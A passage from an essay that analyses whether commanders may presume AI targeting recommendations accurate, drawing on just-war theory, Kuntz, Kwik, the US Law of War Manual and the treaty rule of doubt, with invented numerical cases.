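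The moratorium goes further than a duty to verify every recommendation, though how much further depends on what "basis" means. If the software flags the driver and analysts then find footage of him unloading rockets, the footage is arguably the basis for the attack, and the analysts only used the software to decide where to look. Banning that use as well would require an argument that even a well-checked lead does harm. Human Rights Watch's claims that AI increases the number and speed of attacks and weakens its users' judgement could partly support that argument. But unlike a duty to verify, a ban that broad could also rule out systems that help a force notice civilians.

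### How sure one must be before killing

A duty to verify does not by itself determine how certain the commander must be. Haque (2012) writes in *Killing in the Fog of War* that leading states and scholars let the required certainty vary with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. Haque thinks this can permit soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a one in ten chance that a sleeping man is a rocket commander whose next attack will kill 50 people. On average, killing him would save five lives and take 0.9 innocent lives. Simply weighing these numbers favours killing him, even though he is very probably a civilian.

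Haque objects that such a balance ignores the moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. In Haque's alternative, soldiers may never intentionally kill anyone whom they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises with the harm a mistake would do. A planned killing of someone who poses no immediate threat nearly always requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant. Soldiers must take whatever risks are necessary to reach the required certainty, or else hold their fire. The lorry driver is at home and poses no immediate threat, so on this view a score of 0.90 from an approved system would not be enough.

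In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, Haque applies similar standards to a real strike. In September 2015, aircraft from the coalition fighting Islamic State destroyed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul and killed four people. The coalition had 95 minutes of drone footage, recorded over three days, and intelligence reports about a neighbouring building. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars, but no women or children. In its report, the coalition interpreted this as "access control" and found it consistent with a building used by Islamic State.

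This evidence fitted a family home equally well. Haque argues that verification requires evidence inconsistent with the target's being civilian, and that evidence equally consistent with both possibilities verifies nothing. If men open gates for cars at 80% of an armed group's buildings and at 80% of family homes, seeing them do so does not change the odds that a building belongs to the group. The same test applies to the signs that count against the driver. Fighters may change phones often, but so may poor people with unreliable phones. The habit is evidence against the driver only to the extent that it is more common among fighters than among civilians in the same town.

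*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) proposes replacing Haque's minimum of reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, because relying on beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems. The change is attractive for targeting aids, since a commander may sincerely believe whatever the machine recommends. In the Just Security article, Haque also describes the minimum in terms of evidence, as a reasonable belief based on "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, criticise the tendency to treat the required certainty as a single threshold. States do not agree on a threshold either. In Haque's survey, the Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty, while France and the United Kingdom refer to substantial doubt and allow for the safety of their troops.

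The philosopher Seth Lazar rejects thresholds for a different reason. *In Dubious Battle* argues that the ethics of killing under uncertainty should be part of a broader theory of how to decide when the facts are unknown. Such a theory need not bring back the balance that Haque criticises, because it can count killing an innocent person as much worse than failing to save one. It also avoids a problem with thresholds, which treat a target who barely passes the same as one whose status is almost certain. A presumption of accuracy makes this problem worse, because it lets the commander treat the driver's 0.90 as if it were 1.

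Lazar (2015) adds that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the person was innocent. If two commanders each kill a driver who turns out to be a civilian, one after accepting a 30% chance that he was one and the other after reducing that chance to 2%, the first has done the more serious wrong. A check therefore matters morally even when it fails to prevent a mistake, as long as it made the mistake less likely.

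### Who bears the mistakes

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer retells an episode from the First World War memoir of Frank Richards, a British soldier. Richards and his comrades were clearing cellars with grenades in a French village where some civilians remained. They shouted a warning before throwing, although this could alert any German soldiers below. By taking that risk, they found out that one cellar held a family. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) treats the risks that soldiers must run for civilians as central to Walzer's book.

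Walzer (2020), in *Proportionality and Responsibility*, restates the principle behind the example. Soldiers must intend not to kill civilians, rather than merely lack the intention to kill them, and must take positive measures to that end even if the measures are burdensome. Walzer declines to say how much risk soldiers must accept, except that the added risk must not endanger the mission. Walzer is mainly concerned with civilians near a military target, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to a civilian whom the attackers have mistaken for the target.

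One of Walzer's imaginary junior officers proposes a plan that lowers the risk to soldiers and raises it for civilians. Another proposes a plan that greatly lowers the risk to civilians and slightly raises it for soldiers. Walzer would reject the first plan and, a little less confidently, adopt the second. Using a presumption of accuracy to drop a check and strike sooner resembles the first plan, while adding a check resembles the second.

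Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A check catches 60 of the mistakes but also rejects 45 of the 900 real targets. The check reduces the number of mistaken attacks from 100 to 40, and their share of all attacks from 10% to about 4.5%. But some of the 45 real targets left alone may later kill the attacking side's soldiers or civilians. On these figures, a rule that lets the commander skip the check moves part of the risk from the attacking side to civilians near the enemy.

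Whether this counts as shifting the risk depends on the starting point. If analysts used to study every target for hours, dropping the check removes a protection civilians had. If the force used to bomb on rough guesses, civilians may be safer under the presumption than before, and requiring the check would place a new risk on soldiers. Walzer admits that real wars seldom provide a clear baseline. Article 57 provides one here, because it compares what the attacker did with what was feasible. By that standard, a presumption shifts risk onto civilians whenever it excuses skipping a feasible check that would have caught mistakes.

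Some people think such a shift can be justified. Jeff McMahan describes a view called the priority of combatants, on which soldiers may impose risks on enemy or neutral civilians if they would otherwise face a greater risk themselves. The traditional view denies this, though its supporters disagree about how much extra risk soldiers must accept. *Deontological Distinction in War* gives some support to favoring soldiers, because it gives weight to the special duties that comrades owe one another. But these arguments concern danger to soldiers, so even the priority of combatants gives no reason to omit a check that takes only an analyst's afternoon.

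### Which checks a commander owes

Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, not all possible ones. Wolf explains that states may consider military disadvantages such as delay, the need for extra staff, danger to their own troops and targets that escape. In Wolf's view, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs these disadvantages, although the two need not be in any fixed proportion. Requiring someone to check every recommendation by every available means would therefore go beyond the treaty. In counterfire, where a gun may move within two minutes, the only feasible check might be to look at the map for a school or clinic.

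A more defensible version of the duty to verify requires the commander to ask which checks are feasible for each recommendation and to make sure that someone carries them out. When nobody has found anything wrong, a presumption of accuracy allows the commander to attack, whereas this duty also requires a reason for omitting any useful check. Wolf adds that an attack without the omitted precaution must still meet the minimum standards of distinction. If a method produces an extremely high share of mistakes and its operators do not correct them, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, however burdensome the checks would have been.

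Defenders of reliance can also point out that people verify badly. Human misinterpretation of drone footage contributed to the strike that destroyed the Razzo homes, and Wolf sees no inherent reason why methods that use AI should produce more false identifications than methods that don't. Human operators also make errors by rejecting real targets. Dorsey, on the opposite side, warns against assuming that a system's mistakes hardly matter because a person will correct them.

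These points are objections to weak checks more than to checking itself. According to press reports, the operators of Israel's Lavender system often confirmed only that the recommended person was male. That check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but the pipe driver would have passed it. A rule requiring verification of every recommendation would achieve little unless it also specified checks that can expose the likely errors and the force measured how many errors those checks catch.

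Finally, the demand for verification might seem to rule out much ordinary intelligence, such as informants' reports. Supporters of verification can accept most of this comparison between informants and machines. They ask only for evidence about the particular target, and they can say that nobody should kill the driver at home on a single informant's word either. Haque criticises the Razzo strike, which relied on ordinary intelligence, on the same ground.

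The comparison is stronger when a commander could feasibly have only one good source. If the law allows an attack based on a reliable scout's report in such a case, it is hard to see why equally good evidence from a machine should count for less. But a machine's errors can spread further. A scout who mistakes pipes for rockets misleads one unit about one farm, while a model that makes the same error may flag every farm in the region that stores pipe. The developers can correct the model for all those farms at once, but only after someone checks one and discovers the error.

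## Reliance limited to tested conditions, and the evidence that ends it

A model can repeat one mistake across many farms, so what a force learns about one shed affects how far it should trust the next recommendation. The intermediate position makes reliance depend on such knowledge. For example, a commander is entitled to rely on an approved system to find rocket stores in dry farmland with a particular drone camera if testers have measured its performance in that use. That entitlement does not cover a new use until someone has tested it. In *AI for Military Decision Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues similarly want commanders to balance enthusiasm for decision aids with an understanding of what the aids can and cannot do.

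The image model in the shed case might be approved for farm buildings on the plain in summer but not for hill villages under snow, even though the software is the same.

### Kuntz's case for waiting

Limiting reliance to tested conditions requires knowing where those conditions end, and Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), doubts that the Pentagon knows this. For Kuntz, an algorithm is accurate if it picks out enemy tanks, and nothing else, in a particular battle, and robust if it will also work in a later battle that differs in ways nobody has fully specified. Officials who authorise an operation in advance depend on robustness, and Kuntz sees no sign that the department is building the tools to predict it. Some programmes measure their own systems very well, but their separate measurements do not provide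 a general method.

Kuntz would keep algorithms out of sensitive uses until those tools exist. The main example is a network that finds targets, assigns weapons to them and fires, whether or not a person approves each shot. Generative AI should stay out of such networks for now, because it makes random errors at a rate nobody can predict precisely. Kuntz starts from a presumption against any use of algorithms that pick out people.

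Any sensitive use should also need authorisation in the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how forces may use force. The secretary of defense would approve these rules before each operation. This suits the intermediate position because permission granted for one operation need not carry over to the next. For example, the rules for a campaign in open desert could let the image model recommend vehicles as targets, but not sheds.

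Kuntz accepts looser standards for algorithms that only flag candidates for people to review without severe time pressure. One example is software that scans millions of hours of video for objects that look like improvised bombs, which analysts examine before anyone treats them as targets. Kuntz leaves the definition of "sensitive" open, and a targeting aid might or might not qualify. The aid resembles the video search if analysts spend an afternoon on each shed, but it belongs with the firing networks if they have only three minutes. A force that speeds up its reviews would therefore need better evidence about software it already owns.

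Six months before Kuntz wrote, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) set procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems. But procedures for running tests don't provide a way to predict performance in the next war, and the department's page on *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools as "still emerging". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, that the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updating. Shanahan (2025), in *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, calls for one framework to cover both development and operational use.

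*DOD's AI Balancing Act*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also doubts that enough data exist for a trustworthy autonomous firing network larger than Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. It still considers some warnings about military AI overblown, partly because the tests behind them did not resemble responsible real-world use. That criticism of the laboratory results is reasonable, but it hardly applies to Kuntz, who also wants tests that resemble the intended use. A stronger objection to Kuntz's proposal is the risk of delay. Kuntz thinks the United States urgently needs such networks to deter China and Russia, yet proposes two to four years of experiments before the secretary decides who should run the work.

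### Approval as a provisional judgement

Better prediction would still miss some failures. Kwik's 2025 Asser Institute paper, *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, illustrates this with two invented cases.

In the first case, testers have checked an autonomous drone against the clothing people usually wear in a region, but have missed one traditional pattern that causes a fatal misclassification from a certain angle. Over a month, drones from several platoons kill civilians, and each platoon commander may well dismiss the incident as a freak accident. In the second case, officers use a chat-based targeting aid built on a large language model. Under pressure, they word their requests urgently, which leads the model to favour speed over accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the targets they approved were civilian.

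On Kwik's account, nobody in either case acted unreasonably. Most rules on repeat reviews would not have applied, because they take effect when a system or its surroundings change, and here only people's knowledge had changed. Kwik therefore wants approval to stay provisional. A reviewer who is reasonably convinced that a system is lawful would approve it "pending future information that may defeat this presumption". The force would collect data from deployments without waiting for complaints, and reviewers would revise the approval as soon as the data required it. Kwik's presumption is that a system is lawful, not that its recommendations are true, but the same adverse evidence can undermine both.

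A fresh review would probably take longer than the month in which these civilians died, so Kwik also expects commanders to respond. They might ground the drones, fly them only after surveillance has found no local civilians in the area, or use them only against enemy counterattacks where no civilians are present. Kwik accepts any of these responses but rejects flying whenever nobody in view is wearing distinctive clothing, even though clothing is in fact the cause. The reports show only that the victims were local civilians, and until someone finds the cause, commanders should act on the broadest plausible explanation.

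The chat system is harder to restrict because at first nobody can tell which recommendations the fault has affected, so Kwik would suspend it. Even if engineers then traced the fault to urgent wording, Kwik would withdraw the system for more tests, since a model that responds to urgency might also respond to anger or desperation.

Kwik offers all this as best practice, not as existing law, and admits that tracking civilian harm after every attack could divert resources from other needs.

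### How strong the evidence must be

The simplest rebutting evidence comes from a sensor or witness that contradicts the system. In the shed case, an analyst has seen a tractor deliver more tubes. Suppose the score of 0.91 really meant a 91% chance of rockets, or odds of about ten to one. If tractors make such deliveries at 90% of sheds that hold pipe and 30% of sheds that hold rockets, the sighting divides the odds by three, and the chance of rockets falls to about 77%. Suppose instead that the analyst has no tractor sighting, but a sensor finds hardly any metal in the tubes. If it gives that result at 80% of sheds that hold pipe and 5% of sheds that hold rockets, the reading divides the original odds by 16, and the chance of rockets falls to about 39%.

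If the analyst had to show that the shed probably held no rockets, the metal reading would be enough and the tractor would not, even though the tractor raised the chance of a mistake from 9% to 23%. The intermediate position fits better with the lighter burden, under which credible contrary evidence is enough. The commander is entitled to rely on the machine because of its test record, and an average over many sheds is a poor guide to one with a tractor unloading outside it. Losing that entitlement does not make the shed civilian, and the commander may still attack if other evidence establishes that it holds rockets.

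"Credible" should mean that someone can explain why the evidence would be more likely if the recommendation were wrong than if it were right. An account from a villager who has been inside the shed meets that standard, unlike a general rumour that the army hits farms. Credible evidence normally defeats only the recommendation it concerns. Whoever has it must get it to the person approving the attack or, after approval, to someone who can still stop it.

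### Doubts about one recommendation

The phone match in the shed case comes from a record made last year. Before relying on it, the commander needs to know whether the recorded fact could have changed since someone last confirmed it. The record's age alone does not settle this. A year-old survey of a concrete bunker is probably still good, while yesterday's position for a lorry may be worthless. If the fact could have changed, nobody should rely on a recommendation that depends on it until someone checks again. An undated record deserves less trust than an old one, because nobody can estimate how stale it is.

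A stale record affects every recommendation built on it, and if a whole database lacks dates, everything the system draws from it is affected. The people who maintain the data have to supply the dates, and the software should display them next to the score. A January memorandum from the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) orders the armed services to keep updated catalogues of their data so that AI can use that data more. Those catalogues would help here if they recorded when someone last confirmed each entry.

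A red cross on the shed roof, or children going in and out, calls for a faster response. One credible sighting of either should be enough to halt the attack until someone resolves the doubt. An image model trained to find tubes may have learned nothing about emblems or children, so its high score does not count against the sighting. The enemy could paint a red cross on a rocket store, but the commander would need evidence of that misuse. Anyone who sees a red cross or children there, including a pilot on the way to the target, should report it directly to someone with the power to stop the attack.

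Civilians near a real target raise a different problem. In one of Kuntz's examples, pupils from a civilian school visit an isolated military base. The base is still a military objective, but an algorithm that picks out targets there could now mistake a pupil for a soldier. Kuntz would let the commander on the scene require a higher confidence score during the visit, and calls such a setting "dialable".

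In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, an Army War College paper from about 2022, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff describe how a threshold for human review could work. An image classifier scores each detection between 0 and 1, and analysts re-inspect those that score below the threshold. Mistakes get through if the threshold is too low, but analysts cannot keep up if it is too high. If a dozen analysts had to re-inspect 3,000 detections at ten minutes each, the last one would wait almost 42 hours.

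Lowrance and colleagues therefore combine the confidence score with the commander's tolerance for risk. They avoid sharp cut-offs, so a score of 80% might count as 85% "high" and 15% "moderate". If confidence and risk tolerance are both low, people verify every step. If both are high, the software runs every step except the last, because a person always authorises the attack.

This design lets a commander accept more risk to gain speed, although civilians may bear much of that risk. Under the intermediate position, the commander could require a higher score than the testers used but could not rely on a lower one, because no test supports doing so. A recommendation below the tested threshold would still be a useful lead for analysts.

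An unstable score is also a warning. If the software scores the shed 0.91 from the east and 0.55 from the north, and nothing has moved, the commander should not rely on the higher figure. One such swing defeats the presumption of accuracy for that recommendation, but unexplained swings across many sheds cast doubt on all the software's recommendations. Analysts can report these swings only if the software displays earlier scores as well as the latest. A steady high score is much weaker evidence for the system than an unstable score is against it, because the software can keep giving high scores outside its training conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that nobody can count on operators or current systems to notice the resulting mistakes.

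### Doubts about the whole system

Kuntz imagines an image model that developers trained on winter photographs of Russian exercises in a forest. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are well camouflaged. In another example, both armies use Russian tanks, so a model could recognise a tank perfectly and still recommend an attack on a friendly crew. In such cases, the difference from the tests is enough to end reliance on every recommendation made under the new conditions, even if nobody has found a mistake. Reliance elsewhere can continue.

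Some of these differences are not visible in images. Kuntz describes soldiers who label household objects as suspect or harmless after searching villages full of guerrillas. An algorithm trained on their labels will be biased toward labeling objects as suspect wherever it is used, and a tense patrol relying on it may enter a peaceful village expecting guerrillas.

Every day differs somehow from the tests, so a workable rule has to say which differences count. A sensible rule would include any difference that testers have found to change the error rate, as well as untested ones that plainly alter what the sensor picks up, such as a new season, or what the object means, such as a new owner of the tanks. The testers have to give users a plain list of the conditions they covered. Kuntz wants each fighting unit to compare that list with its own operation as a regular duty, and to train in exercises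 where something unusual in the scenario breaks the software's assumptions. Even so, Kwik's testers had covered regional clothing and still missed the fatal pattern. This is probably the most serious weakness of the intermediate position, because a commander's operation can match the list of tested conditions and still differ from what was actually tested.

An enemy can also cause the mismatch deliberately. Kuntz gives the example of missiles that always veer right in peacetime flights until programmers make them veer left on the day of the attack. Altering a few pixels can make an algorithm classify a photograph of a university building as a dinosaur, though people see no difference. A decoy launcher usually makes one recommendation wrong, along with those for similar objects nearby, but corrupted training data can affect everything the system produces.

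It is hard to say how much evidence of tampering should end reliance on a system. Successful tampering leaves few traces, so a force that waits for proof may wait too long. But if a hint were enough to shut the system down, the enemy could disable it by planting hints. A reasonable compromise is to verify individual recommendations when there is a hint of tampering and to suspend the system when there is a specific finding, such as altered data files. The technical staff who make that finding must tell every unit that uses the same model.

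Kwik's proposal is mainly meant to collect evidence of recent errors in similar cases. Suppose that tests gave an error rate of 5%, and that five platoons each use the system in four attacks and each hit one civilian. If the test figure were right, a platoon would still have about a 19% chance of at least one error in four attacks, so each commander could reasonably put it down to bad luck. Five or more errors in 20 attacks would happen by chance only about once in 400 times, so the evidence becomes strong only when someone combines the reports.

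Platoons therefore need to report failures to one another and to their superiors. Once these reports reveal a pattern, no unit can justifiably rely on recommendations of that kind, even if its own system has never failed, because all the units run the same algorithm. Kwik suggests that systems log every input and output, as flight recorders do, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

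A software update can end reliance even if no one has reported an error. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Pentagon's January strategy calls for the ability to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If a model changed every 30 days and retesting took three weeks, commanders could rely on it for only nine days in each cycle.

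A retrained model should count as such an update, but a correction to the map display should not. Kwik quotes a 2023 US directive that requires a new senior review of a modified autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. The directive does not cover software that only advises people, but its list of changes would suit targeting aids well. The developer has to announce each change, and every recommendation should carry a version number so that the commander can see whether the tests still apply.

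### Whether the commander must look

Much of this evidence reaches the commander only if someone looks for it. The date of the phone record is in a database, the other platoons' errors are in their own reports, and the update is in a developer's notes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that the force could find evidence against 60 of them, but that the evidence against only ten would reach the commander without a search. A commander who waits for evidence will act on 90 mistakes, while one whose staff look for it will act on 40. Without a duty to look, the intermediate position would in practice differ little from relying on an approved system until there is a reason not to.

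If commanders only had a duty to respond to reports of errors, a force could also protect them by collecting no reports. Kwik points out that, without monitoring, nobody can fault a commander for failing to act on a pattern of errors, because the risk was not yet foreseeable. Kwik adds that most after-action assessments cover whether the attack achieved its military aim and seldom record the effect on civilians.

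If the duty to look for evidence had no limit, tested conditions would no longer matter, because someone would have to search for evidence about every target by every feasible means. Supporters of verification already demand this.

A narrower duty would keep the position distinct. The force would continuously look for evidence about the system and its conditions of use. For each recommendation, someone would answer a few questions from information already on file: how old the data are, whether testing covered this use, whether the score is stable, and whether there have been recent errors or updates. The commander would have to make sure someone had asked these questions. In the shed case, the answers would show that the phone match was a year old, and the commander could not rely on the recommendation until someone had checked the match.

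If the phone record was fresh and every other answer was satisfactory, however, nobody would have to watch for a tractor or ask a supplier whether the farmer had bought pipe. A duty to verify every recommendation would require such checks where feasible. The intermediate position therefore accepts the mistakes that occur within tested conditions and leave no trace in the records. There could be many of them if the system is wrong one time in ten in its tests. As with reliance in general, accepting them is easiest to defend in counterfire.

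### Practised judgement

No list of questions can cover everything an experienced person might notice. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people with good character, practised judgement and some basic knowledge of a system can use it responsibly even if nobody understands how it reaches its outputs. They compare the user with an animal handler, who can tell from small cues what the animal is likely to do. An analyst who has worked with the image model for a year might have learned to distrust its high scores for anything under a tarpaulin.

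Wood and Rebera are more cautious than this comparison may suggest. Their default is not to use an opaque system at all. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and would have a commander hand tasks to such a system only to avoid running out of it before the important decisions. Even then, the commander should first consider more predictable software or delegating to subordinates. They also think superiors should keep opaque systems away from people who cannot recognise their own limits.

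This is a good reason to ration the use of such systems, but it does not explain why anyone should believe their recommendations. An exhausted commander needs help more than a rested one, but has the same grounds for thinking that the shed holds rockets. Wood and Rebera also say that someone who has delegated tasks correctly should finish the day with almost no judgement left, since any surplus would show that the delegation was unnecessary. That seems unwise for targeting, because a commander needs some judgement in reserve to recognise rebutting evidence such as the tractor, which may appear in the last entry of the day.

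The comparison with an animal handler also depends on feedback. The handler sees the dog lose the trail, but the analyst may never learn that a destroyed shed held pipe. Without the kind of monitoring Kwik proposes, a year's experience could make the analyst more confident but no more skilled. Frequent updates make the problem worse, because the analyst has to get to know a new model each time. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may replace a model before anyone has fully reviewed it.

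They present judgement as an addition to technical and institutional safeguards, and they acknowledge that bias and fatigue can distort it. Within those limits, practised judgement is probably most useful as rebutting evidence. An experienced analyst's distrust of an entry should be enough to send it back for a check, even if the analyst cannot fully explain it and the check causes some delay or occasionally lets a target escape. But if the model has never been tested on winter images, the same analyst's feeling that it is right about a snow-covered shed should not restore the commander's entitlement to rely on it, because nobody can tell whether that feeling comes from skill or from a habit of accepting the model's output.

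## Whether current law and military doctrine allow the presumption

No treaty mentions a presumption of accuracy, so an armed force that wanted one would have to write it into its own manuals and orders. Those orders would have to be consistent with the existing legal presumption that people and everyday objects are civilian in case of doubt. The United States has not joined the treaty that contains this rule, but its Defense Department adopted its own version in 2023, and lawyers have since argued about what it takes to rebut it.

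### The civilian presumption in the US manual

The US Department of Defense had long held that the law required no presumption of civilian status and that adopting one would be unwise, according to Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), on the Lieber Institute's Articles of War blog. It reversed that view on 31 July 2023 in a revision of its *Law of War Manual*. The general counsel's announcement, reproduced in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, also introduced a new subsection on feasible precautions for verifying targets. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, considers the legal change significant but thinks it leaves commanders confused about how to apply it.

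Under paragraph 5.4.3.2, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that it is a military objective. If nothing indicates that a man is a member of the armed forces, he counts as a civilian. A commander may then attack him only if the available information, evaluated in good faith, indicates that he is taking a direct part in hostilities. Houses, schools and places of worship have similar protection.

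To displace the presumption, a commander needs an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, and "mere speculation" is never enough. There is no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on circumstances such as the time and resources available, the danger to friendly troops, the expected military advantage and the risk a mistake would pose to civilians.

The rule of doubt in *Additional Protocol I* takes effect if doubt remains after the commander has considered the evidence, whereas the Manual's presumption applies from the start and gives way when information points to a military objective. If the footage of the farm shed suggests rockets but the commander still has some doubt, the treaty's wording protects the shed, provided that a shed counts as an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes. Under the Manual's wording, the footage may already have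 displaced the presumption if the commander honestly believes that the tubes are rockets and is not just guessing. The Manual's opening sentence also covers objects of every kind, while the treaty's presumption covers only those normally in civilian use. More objects therefore start out protected under the Manual, but they lose that protection more easily.

In *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, published in Articles of War, Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, doubts that the change will affect careful commanders. In Corn's experience, they never attacked without information to justify it. Corn is troubled that the Manual does not specify how much information is enough. Similarly, telling jurors to presume a defendant innocent means little unless they are also told how strong the proof of guilt must be.

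Good faith normally describes a state of mind, so it does not fill this gap. A commander can honestly believe something that no reasonable commander would have believed on the same facts. Corn asks whether such a commander has violated the law of war, or even committed manslaughter under US military law, and finds no clear answer in the Manual. The ban on speculation suggests that the belief needs some objective basis, but Corn thinks the drafters could have written "reasonable" if they had meant it.

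Targeting aids make the gap more serious because an officer who accepts a score of 0.91 from an approved system will usually believe it honestly, and a number with two decimal places does not look like speculation. A presumption of accuracy would supply the measure that Corn finds missing, since approval plus a recommendation would always be enough, but the measure would be the same for a gun in a field and a man asleep at home.

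The word "information" causes difficulties too. In another post (Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*), Kobi Leins, an expert on AI governance, and Helen Durham, an expert on humanitarian law, discuss where the information comes from. Companies now own much of it. Satellite data need calibration and validation, and someone may have tampered with them. Leins and Durham ask, without answering, who is responsible for the data's accuracy, how much a commander must know about questioning the data, and who can still meaningfully question an automated system built on them. Paragraph 5.4.3.2 gives a machine's output no special status, which suggests that commanders must evaluate it in good faith like any other information.

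### Whether the two presumptions conflict

The presumption of accuracy concerns a system, while the presumption of civilian status concerns a person or object, so in principle both can apply. A court can presume that a defendant is innocent and also that a tested speed camera measured correctly. The camera's reading is evidence, but the court must still decide whether it proves that the defendant committed the offence, since someone else may have been driving. Similarly, a commander might presume that a shed is civilian and that the system is accurate, and let the system's output displace the presumption that the shed is civilian.

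The comparison works if the output is a measurement, such as the length of the tubes. But a recommendation identifies the shed as a target, and the commander is supposed to make that judgment. A closer comparison would be a camera that printed "guilty" under the photograph. If a court presumed this camera accurate, the presumption of innocence would protect only drivers whose photographs were not marked "guilty".

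Suppose a system examines records on 100,000 men and recommends 1,000 of them as targets. Before it runs, the military must presume that all 100,000 are civilians, and anyone who wants to attack one of them needs information about him. Under a presumption of accuracy, the 1,000 would count as fighters until someone found evidence against the recommendations. The civilian presumption would then protect only the other 99,000, whom nobody is proposing to attack.

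The treaty's version of the civilian presumption also depends on doubt, and a score of 0.91 leaves some. A presumption of accuracy would let the commander ignore that doubt, even if it was large enough to bar the attack under the treaty. A state that has joined the treaty cannot use its own manual to override it, so the civilian presumption should prevail when the two presumptions conflict. The argument is less direct for the United States, whose civilian presumption is in a manual that the department can revise. But the Manual derives that presumption from the principle of distinction, which binds all states as customary law.

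A machine's recommendation can still be useful information, and sometimes it could be enough by itself to overcome the presumption that a target is civilian. Counterfire is the most likely case, because a recommendation to attack a gun rests on fire that radar has just detected, and there is hardly time to consult another source.

In earlier work that Schmitt and Schauss summarise, Corn borrows a scale of proof from US constitutional law on searches. The lowest standard, reasonable suspicion, would be enough for presumptive enemy targets such as military equipment. Corn would require probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, a preponderance of the evidence for civilians taking part in hostilities, and something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets far from active fighting.

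The shed and the pipe-delivery driver are higher on that scale than the gun. The commander also has nine days of footage of the shed, a date for the phone record and a report on the owner. The Manual's test refers to the available information, so the commander has to weigh all of this along with the score. In a deliberate attack, the recommendation will rarely be the only information available.

A system's recommendation should therefore be enough on its own to displace the presumption of civilian status only if a sensor has detected something distinctively military, testers have measured how often the system interprets such detections correctly, and nobody can obtain other relevant information in time. A score based on changes of phone and address would not qualify, because the software could then remove a person's presumed civilian status just by selecting him.

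A narrower presumption would avoid the conflict. The commander could presume, without requiring proof before each attack, that approved software had worked as designed, and give its output the weight that its test record supports. The comparison with a speed camera supports only this narrower presumption. The commander would still have to decide whether all the information together showed that the target was a military objective.

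### How much doubt bars an attack

An attack can be lawful even when some doubt remains. Schmitt and Schauss report that the diplomats who drafted *Additional Protocol I* between 1974 and 1977 did not specify how much doubt is allowed. Australia proposed that a person of doubtful status should count as a civilian until someone established otherwise. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that this protection should end once there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both proposals and did not define "doubt".

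Later documents have not settled the matter. An expert manual on air and missile warfare sets the threshold of doubt at the level that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, records agreement among its experts that an attack made with some doubt is not automatically a violation, but calls the threshold unsettled. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine presumed that objects were civilian but contained no such presumption for people.

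The rules of engagement for US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate. Schmitt and Schauss treat this requirement as a policy that does not show what the law requires. They find general agreement only on the minimum standard that speculation cannot justify an attack.

Above that minimum, Schmitt and Schauss accept more doubt as the value of the target rises. In simplified form, an attack is justified at this stage if:

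value of the intended effect × probability of achieving it > weight of the harm from a mistake × probability of that harm

The probability on the left has three factors: the chance that the identification is correct, the chance that the attack destroys the target, and the strength of the connection between destroying it and the effect the commander wants. The probability on the right is the chance that the identification is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the attack destroys whatever is there.

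Suppose that reducing rocket fire by attacking the shed has a value of 10 and mistakenly destroying a farm building has a weight of 30. The attack has a 90% chance of destroying the shed, and the connection between destroying it and reducing rocket fire is 0.8. If the shed has a 91% chance of holding rockets, the left side is 10 × 0.91 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 6.6. The right side is 30 × 0.09 × 0.9, or about 2.4, so the attack passes the test. It would fail the test if the chance of rockets fell below about 79%. On the earlier figures, seeing a tractor deliver more tubes lowers that chance to 77%, which is just low enough to stop the attack.

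Suppose that removing the lorry driver has a value of only 1 and the other figures stay the same. The identification would have to be more than 97% certain, and his score of 0.90 is well below that. A score high enough for one target can be too low for another, so the people who approve a system cannot decide in advance what score is high enough, because they do not know who or what the target will be.

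A presumption of accuracy would remove the comparison. If the commander treats the identification as correct, the probability of a mistake becomes zero, so the right side of the comparison is also zero and any target with some military value passes. Schmitt and Schauss note that with a completely certain identification, only proportionality would be left to consider. But proportionality concerns incidental harm to other people and objects, so it would give no weight to the life of a driver wrongly recommended as a target.

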